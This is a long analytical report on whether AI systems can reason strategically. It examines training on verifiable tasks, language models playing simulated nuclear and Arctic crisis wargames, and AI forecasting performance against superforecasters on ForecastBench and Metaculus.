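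The reason newer models play this way is less clear. Allen and McDonald suggest that tuning models for coding and science tests may have made them worse at handling uncertainty, but they did not test this. The scoring could explain part of it, because the standard prompt didn't specify what to maximise, and a model that took profit as its goal would do badly on a score that gives profit a third of the weight. The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course that covered this dilemma.

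The result shows that a model can get much better at science questions while getting worse at a task that looks like strategy. It is not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is a worse strategist than an MBA student, and the newest models in the study date from late 2025.

### What a crisis lacks

The battery simulation has fixed rules and allows unlimited attempts, but it leaves the goal open, and that alone made the results hard to interpret. A crisis between states lacks nearly all the features that make a game easy to learn.

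| | Stratego | A crisis between two states |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete | Either side can do something nobody had considered |
| Payoffs | Win, draw or loss | Peace, territory and reputation, which ministers weigh differently |
| Repetition | 163 million games | One attempt |
| Feedback | Certain, at the end of each game | Often years later, and open to dispute |

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful, prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing, late or misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001) he retold the story of a New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

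Stratego is a kind environment in this sense, even though players bluff. Deterrence is wicked because when a government threatens a rival and no attack follows, the government cannot tell whether the threat worked or the rival never meant to attack.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used "wicked" for a different difficulty in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They wrote that a wicked problem has no definitive statement, no clear point at which it is solved and no final test of a solution. Each attempt also changes the situation, so planners cannot build a motorway just to see how it works. Someone who thinks poverty is a lack of income and someone who thinks it is a lack of education are working on different problems. Better feedback will not settle which of them is right.

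A simulator can help with the lack of repetition and quick results that Hogarth describes. It cannot do much about the lack of an agreed goal that Rittel and Webber describe, because the simulator's designers have to choose a goal before anyone can play. The designers also have to decide how rivals react, so a model trained in a simulated nuclear crisis would learn their theory of deterrence, whether or not it is true.

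People also learn poorly in wicked environments. The experts Tetlock studied had spent whole careers in one, and their forecasts were still not very accurate. An AI system that learns nothing from feedback about wars might still match human strategists, if they have learned very little from it either.

### Do checkable tasks get solved first?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is, and if checks take seconds, can run many at a time, closely track quality, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

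A sudoku meets most of these conditions, but a new diet meets very few, because anyone can propose one in a sentence and it takes years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei expects a "jagged edge" in which AI is far better at tasks that can be checked than at those that can't.

He offers no measurements to show that the relationship is proportional, so his claim is best read as a rule of thumb. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says that a benchmark without easy checks would be unlikely to become popular, so this success may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to test. The mechanism is still convincing, because a training method that needs tens of thousands of checked results cannot learn directly from a type of event that happens twice a century.

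AI won't necessarily stay bad at such problems. A person can prepare for a rare crisis by studying related things, and perhaps a model can too. There are three main proposals for how it could do so.

### Rubrics and resolved forecasts

One proposal is to replace the answer key with a second model that scores answers. Experts write a rubric listing the features a good answer should have, and the second model marks each answer against it. Alternatively, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and use it to score whole responses.

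Yin and colleagues tested a reward model of this kind by training copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. On a standard test of open-ended conversation, the untrained model scored 4, the copy trained on checkable mathematics scored 30, and the copy trained on conversation with the reward model scored 61. The conversation-trained copy, which was trained without an answer key, also scored 79.2 on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 for the mathematics-trained copy. Precise checks may therefore matter less than Wei's rule suggests.

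But another language model judged the conversation test, so a high score means that the answers were the kind such a model rates highly. Graders could use a rubric to check whether a memo written in July 1914 considered Russian mobilisation, but not whether its advice would have prevented the war.

Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, more modestly suggests that a model can verify parts of a problem separately. For example, software could check the fuel and port capacity in a plan for a naval blockade, but it would still be unclear how the blockaded country would respond. People also have to decide which parts to test, and Alperen Keles points out that the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them.

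Another proposal is to train models to forecast real events. Developers take questions that were resolved after the model's training text ends, ask the model for probabilities and reward low Brier scores. If an event has a true chance p and the model outputs q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the true probability. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way on prediction-market questions and reported that it matched or beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model.

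A model's political forecasts can be scored against what happens, but the scores are noisy. A model that correctly gives an event a 70% chance still scores poorly 30% of the time, so training needs many questions. Such training also favours questions that resolve soon, as forecasting tests do.

### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

The most ambitious reply is that reasoning is general, so a model that learns to reason from mathematics and code can apply that skill to diplomacy. If that were true, it would hardly matter that diplomatic problems have no known correct answers.

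Training on one kind of task can improve performance on another. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised the score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9, although the prompts contained almost no programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that improved on all six outside benchmarks after training on 1,700 coding tasks. One benchmark used software projects lasting several hours, far longer than anything in the model's training, and the model's completion rate rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. But all six benchmarks tested work with software.

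The training method also matters. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. In their controlled experiments, the gains of models that learned from rewards carried over to other areas fairly well, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost other abilities. Yin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Training their model to imitate mathematics solutions cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 43% to 10%.

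Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* found that learning to pick out correct mathematics solutions helped a model pick out correct code, but the reverse gave little benefit. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models in simulated social settings improved their mathematics, which at least suggests that the two kinds of reasoning overlap. Statecraft would need transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to social reasoning. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer beyond the training domain as "actively debated".

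There is good evidence that skills transfer between related subjects with checkable answers, but the evidence for transfer to open-ended subjects is much weaker. Yin and colleagues' mathematics-trained model got better at conversation, but was only about half as good as the model trained for it. Of the tests here, the battery simulation comes closest to testing strategy. Its scores rose along with scores on hard science questions until early 2025, then fell as the science scores kept rising.

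## How do language models behave in simulated international crises?

A wargame is a simulation of a conflict or crisis in which players make decisions for the parties. Governments use wargames to study situations that have never happened, such as a nuclear war between two great powers. In the last few years, researchers have begun to replace the human players with language models. A simulated crisis is closer to statecraft than a board game or a battery company is, but researchers still have to decide what counts as playing well, and they have made very different choices.

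### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads to the other's 347, but only 16 army divisions to the other's 140. The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for mineral deposits and a standoff over a disputed territory. Each turn had four steps:

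1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far the opponent's words had matched its deeds.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both sides' moves at the same time and updated the balance of territory.

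The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen move with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended.

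### Why did deadlines reverse the results?

Claude won two-thirds of its games against other models, but results reversed sharply between two kinds of scenario. Some had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, while others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
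| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| All games against other models | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided using nuclear weapons, even while it was losing. Its opponents came to expect this and pushed harder. With a deadline, it escalated as time ran out. In the race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In a standoff against Claude, it was about one point from total defeat with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

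The reversal rests on very few games. If deadlines had no effect, a swing at least as large as Claude's would still occur about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples), and the same is true for GPT-5.2. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one of them, both sides were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", which is a reason to escalate with or without a deadline. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios.

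No people played the game, so the win rates only compare the models with each other. Claude was better at this game than the two other models when it had plenty of time. A human expert might have beaten all three, or might have refused to threaten to destroy cities in order to win.

### How well did the models read their opponents?

Payne measured forecast error as the distance between the predicted and actual moves on his numbered scale. The average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude overestimated and underestimated its opponents' aggression about equally, while GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate it and Gemini tended to overestimate it.

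Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, but 50 points is a wide margin. The first 100 points of the scale cover everything from returning to the starting positions to all-out conventional war. A forecast of formal diplomatic protests (3 points) would therefore count as close even if the rival sent troops across the border (50 points), which a foreign ministry would consider a serious failure. It would be useful to compare the forecasts with a simple rule that predicts each opponent will repeat its last move, because a model that can't beat that rule has learned little about its opponent.

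Some of the models' worst prediction errors came when accuracy mattered most. Near the end of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often made threats without carrying them out, and predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated into full nuclear war.

### Nuclear weapons and the missing concessions

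Accounts of the study give conflicting figures for nuclear use. According to the paper itself, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in 95% of games, and the level of threats against cities in 76%. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

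The 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because it counts every move from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher moves on the scale are threats rather than strikes. Even allowing for this, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have since 1945.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with "symbolic gestures of restraint", but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The most accommodating move the models made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves.

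The rules make this behavior less puzzling. A side that conceded lost territory to any opponent that didn't, and got nothing in return. In the alliance scenario, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect. The scoring also gave threats against cities their full value only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one.

In a real crisis, a country can get something in return for a concession. In 1962 the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that removed Soviet missiles from Cuba. Payne's scoring doesn't allow for a trade that leaves both sides better off, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence that the models would never make one.

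### Comparisons with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of MBA students on four exercises about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Instructors had already run the exercises with the students. Each group played one country or organisation, and in each round it picked an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

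In the first round, Gemini and Claude each picked the same action as the students a little over half the time. Grok had the lowest agreement, at 25%. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from choosing at random among three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models changed their strategies differently from people as the crises became more complicated. A simpler explanation may be that the students had more information. They heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but the published prompt has a model make every country's decisions for both rounds in a single reply. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, the models had to choose their second moves without knowing how the first had turned out.

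The models' explanations were much more cooperative than the reasoning in Payne's game, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. About a third relied mainly on strategic stability and de-escalation, and few were openly adversarial. But the stability category also included deterrence and the balance of power, and another language model classified the explanations. Every model's actions became more severe in the second round, as did the students'.

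Agreement with students is also a poor measure of skill, since nobody knows whether the students chose well. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made a more demanding comparison, between models and national security experts responding to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The models are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But a claim that models match experts would still need this kind of comparison.

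In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced an older OpenAI model playing Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Wolfe calls the model ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

The AI system's response to the crisis was impressive for a model not built for the task. When Norway tried to board the platform, the system sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés urged restraint, while others wanted to keep up the pressure.

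The attachés and outside experts on Russia judged the AI system's play coherent, but too rational and measured for the Kremlin. The system never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk. It once proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which didn't seem to serve any Russian goal. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the exercise can't show how much better an expert would have done.

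The experts were also judging realism rather than skill, so they would have scored a model higher for copying the Kremlin's mistakes and might have scored it lower for finding a better policy. Planners who want to prepare for Russia need that realism, but a government looking for advice needs a model that can find the better policy.

### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to find the same aggression as Payne but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the AI players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle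 the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models, but they say so tentatively because they ran each version only a few times. In their first two versions, unlike in Payne's game, the players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference could explain the restraint.

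Two other nuclear specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and cover much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so the published text that models learn from mostly contains the threats.

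Payne puts more weight on differences between models. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. He suspects this restraint comes from the stage of training in which human raters reward preferred answers, but he can't confirm it without access to the details of OpenAI's training.

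All three explanations are probably partly true, but they explain different things. The rules of Payne's game reward escalation, but GPT-5.2 showed restraint under them, so they can't be the whole explanation. The CSIS benchmark also suggests this, because its questions offer no territory to win and one model still recommended force more than twice as often as another. The training text might explain a shared tendency to escalate, but it is less likely to explain the differences between models, since the leading models were probably trained on much of the same text.

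Goals and scoring also matter. In the Arctic wargame, the instructions penalised escalation, and the AI system kept its pressure below the level of open conflict. In Payne's game, the scoring rewarded escalation, and most of the play was aggressive. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits what happened when League and Dawson told Red to win.

League and Dawson propose a direct test using one fixed version of one model in one scenario. Researchers would vary only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. Until someone does this, the rate of nuclear use in any study is best treated as a result about that particular game.

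The answer affects whether a model has human-level strategic reasoning. If a model will use nuclear weapons to win a border dispute because it was told to win, it is following instructions well but making a terrible strategic decision, since a good adviser would say the territory isn't worth using nuclear weapons over.

### Does the written reasoning drive the choice?

The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions among President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. They discussed credibility, reputation and how opponents would interpret their moves. Payne compares Claude's strategic sophistication to graduate-level analysis, but a model can write a good analysis and then choose its moves for other reasons.

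Payne tried to guard against this by making the models write their assessments and forecasts before they chose, then feeding that text into the next step. The models therefore could not have invented the assessments afterwards to fit the choice. He also points out that Claude's words matched its behaviour. It described a threat against cities as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons, and it never went beyond that threat in 14 games.

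Accurate analysis doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often accurately described its worsening position and then carried on as before. Even when a model writes an analysis before making a decision, that doesn't prove the analysis influenced the decision. A stronger test would be to change the written assessment, for example by reversing its judgement of the opponent, and see whether the model chooses a different move.

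Models may also seem strategic because they are recalling their training data. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. The states in Payne's games resemble the Cold War superpowers, so his games could have the same problem. He replies that models copying the Cold War would have managed the crises carefully, as the real governments did, and that the three models would have behaved alike. This is a fair reply to the charge that the models were replaying events, but a weaker one to Panda and Reddie's explanation, because Cold War theorists wrote a great deal about nuclear wars that never took place.

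### Should language models play wargames at all?

Specialists disagree about whether games like these are useful. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues take the optimistic view in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025) that language models are approaching experts' ability at strategic planning. Panda and Reddie think that calling games between AI systems "wargames" is a category error. In their view, a wargame exists to study human judgement under pressure, and the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they were thinking, is essential. A game without people produces data about language models but little evidence of how a human president would act.

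They would rather use AI to support human players. A model could do this without being a good strategist, by writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond, helping umpires judge unusual moves and looking for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as an expert does. In a matrix wargame, players argue in ordinary language for what their moves should achieve, and an umpire or the group decides what happens. Cohen argues that human players' grudges, preferences and forgetfulness make a game more like a real conflict. She also doubts that a model would keep the discussions confidential.

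Her point about human flaws is a good reason not to use AI players to predict what people will do, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could be good at strategy, because a government would welcome an adviser without grudges. "Ever" is also a strong word for a prediction about such a fast-changing technology.

League and Dawson reply that the people making decisions in future crises may well have AI advisers. If so, a wargame without AI would omit part of the decision-making, and researchers would need to study both how models behave under pressure and how much their human colleagues listen to them. This seems right, and it makes games between models worth running even if they reveal nothing about human psychology.

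Payne proposes using language models for simulation, not for making nuclear decisions. He argues that models can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people, and so test ideas about deterrence and alliances that there are few historical cases to check against. But he says researchers must first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't.

That condition is hard to meet. Running one model a thousand times measures its tendencies precisely, but if the model is biased, every run will share the bias. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematical solutions to simple games, with historical crises and with human players. Mathematical solutions exist only for games much simpler than a real crisis, and the outcomes of historical crises may be in the models' training data. Human players are probably the best comparison, although they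 know that their mistakes won't kill anyone.

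## Can AI forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were predicting events a few weeks or months ahead about as accurately as the best human forecasters, as far as anyone could measure. Forecasting contests have an advantage over simulated crises because their predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. The remaining disputes are mostly about whether the human forecasters had a fair chance, and whether AI forecasts add any information beyond betting-market prices.

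### How ForecastBench works

The most widely cited evidence comes from ForecastBench, the test behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). ForecastBench releases new questions every two weeks, and AI systems answer each with a probability. The research group Epoch AI points out that there is no risk of contamination, because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer.

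Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. A typical one is whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date than it is today. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a 36% chance. Market questions more often concern one-off events, such as an election.

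The human side of the comparison is a group of 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The current AI systems have all answered different questions, some of them harder, so their Brier scores can't be compared directly with the superforecasters'. ForecastBench deals with this by adjusting for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market price would have earned. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published code and data, shows how this works for the superforecasters:

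1. On the 57 market questions from their round that have been resolved, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003.
2. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which means they were slightly more accurate than the market.
3. ForecastBench adds the market's average score over its whole pool of questions, 0.0769, to give 0.0596.
4. It converts this to a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% every time would score 50.

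The overall result is the unweighted average of the market and dataset scores, so those 57 market questions together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

Scores on the index are only comparable if they come from the same day. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. The pool of questions had become harder, which changed the number added in the third step.

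### Inside a forecasting harness

Most of the top entries are ordinary language models inside a harness built for forecasting. The start-up Cassi AI had the highest-ranked system in July 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described an earlier version, which worked as follows:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
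2. A search service fetches current news and documents, and the system discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models, at that time OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, each produce a forecast with reasons.
4. Another model reads the reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a prediction market and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

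The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain given that the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters was only 0.017 at the time.

xAI did equally well with a much simpler system. It gave its Grok model the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. So a general model with standard tools was already close to the top. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

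A harness can also improve one model's forecasts without improving another's. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a running summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Adding the summary raised the Brier Index of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3 points but didn't improve GPT-5.4's. Murphy tested on past questions, using models trained before the events and searches that filtered out later pages. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results, so the absolute scores may be slightly too high.

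### The July 2026 finding

In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from past progress and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably done so.

The announcement is based on a statistical test of whether the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

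A high p-value does not prove equality, since a test with very few questions would also fail to find a difference. The Institute says that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, which surprised few people because a program can look up thousands of past values faster than a person can. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, since they often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

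### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on a public forecasting site. An AI system won it for the first time in the contest that ended on 5 September 2026, Hindustan Times reports, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

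The cup is a weaker test than it looks, partly because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Its scoring also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose writer works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, its writer said the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

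Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions before the events. In the table, a score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
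| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the 95% range for the AI team's score at −4.87 to 2.37, so a gap as large as the one in 2025 was very unlikely, but a small lead for either side was possible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935.

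The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system that summer, though Pros held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most AI systems were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Parity therefore applies only to a handful of well-built systems, and an organisation that picks a forecasting bot at random shouldn't expect it.

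### Was the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment has made the most detailed case against the ForecastBench comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are good. Its main complaint, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), is that the comparison is partly extrapolated, because the superforecasters and the AI systems never answered the same questions.

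It also says the study didn't show the superforecasters at their best. They had to answer many questions under severe time limits, didn't work in teams and couldn't update their answers. About eight of them answered each question, while a basic commercial job uses at least 16. AI developers have meanwhile had two years to study how the dataset questions work.

An AI system could also pass the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected this to happen eventually because so many systems keep trying. Early results do fluctuate. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April.

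The Metaculus comparison, which also found a near tie, addresses much of this. Both sides forecast the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus let the Pros see and discuss each other's forecasts, at least in an earlier season. Luck is a poor explanation for a gap shrinking from 20 points to about one, though it might explain one AI system topping one leaderboard.

The ForecastBench comparison is also unfair to AI in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison is between a single model and the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

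### Do AI systems beat the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent market price, and some models repeat it. Good Judgment cites the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of 122 matched exactly. Prices are fairly accurate, so a model can get a decent score by copying them, without any forecasting ability.

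Dominus tested 527 entries with enough resolved questions against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests, without which some entries would pass by luck.

The price also accounts for most of the score of ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have few tools. Without the price, they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

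The superforecasters also saw the prices and didn't pass the corrected test either. Tested alone, they beat the market with a p-value of 0.017, and Cassi with one of 0.004. Dominus considers it fair to test these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference point since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by ranking first on much of the same data.

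The test is also harder than the headline result suggests. It compares each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due, but the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate. An entrant that copied the older price would therefore have scored slightly worse than the market benchmark. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard beat the older price.

Forecasters had little room to beat the market because half of the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Murphy ran into the same difficulty. His agent clearly beat a simple rule that used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions, but its lead on the 200 market questions alone was small enough to be due to chance.

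Trading profits would be more direct evidence, since a trader only makes money by beating the price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) thinks we should expect large profits once AI overtakes human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the start-up FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000.

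The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. An unskilled bettor making fair bets has up to a one in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, so on a platform with enough gamblers someone will, and people hear about the winners. FutureSearch's return is more believable as evidence of skill, but a few months of modest profit could easily be luck.

The objection weakens the claim that AI has better judgement than the market, but it does much less to weaken the claim that AI matches superforecasters, who had the same information and did about as well. Forecasters are most useful on questions that have no market. A team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

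### Forecasting a war

Neither contest reports a separate score for international politics, which a claim about geopolitical reasoning would need. Li and colleagues tested such reasoning more directly by giving models only the news available at successive moments of the 2026 Middle East war. The number of articles grew from 158 before the first strikes to 1,787 a week later, though the longest collections had to be cut to fit. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and a smaller Qwen model.

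The models did best on trade and energy. After attacks on oil tankers, Claude identified that insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz in practice by cancelling cover, even if ships could still get through. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other and that poorer buyers in South and Southeast Asia would run short first. Both answers follow from facts that were in the news or are well known, such as who buys the gas and what they can afford.

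The models disagreed more about what governments would do. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, all of them identified war as a serious risk. Claude argued that the American build-up was so large that the United States would lose too much credibility by backing down. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress at the Geneva talks and put a higher probability on sanctions or diplomacy. Gemini also rated direct British involvement fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, while Claude and GPT-5.4 noted that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

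These are mistakes a human analyst might make. A government that wants to bluff and one that wants to attack will both move ships and talk to reporters, so more news doesn't necessarily help tell them apart. The pattern also fits ForecastBench, where AI caught up on regular statistics before one-off events.

The study is weak evidence of how good the models are. Li and colleagues describe it as a case study, not a benchmark, and base their conclusions mostly on reading the answers after the events, when arguments that turned out right are bound to look wiser. They also had no human analysts answer the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether a foreign ministry's Iran desk would have done better or worse.

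### Which start-ups will raise the most?

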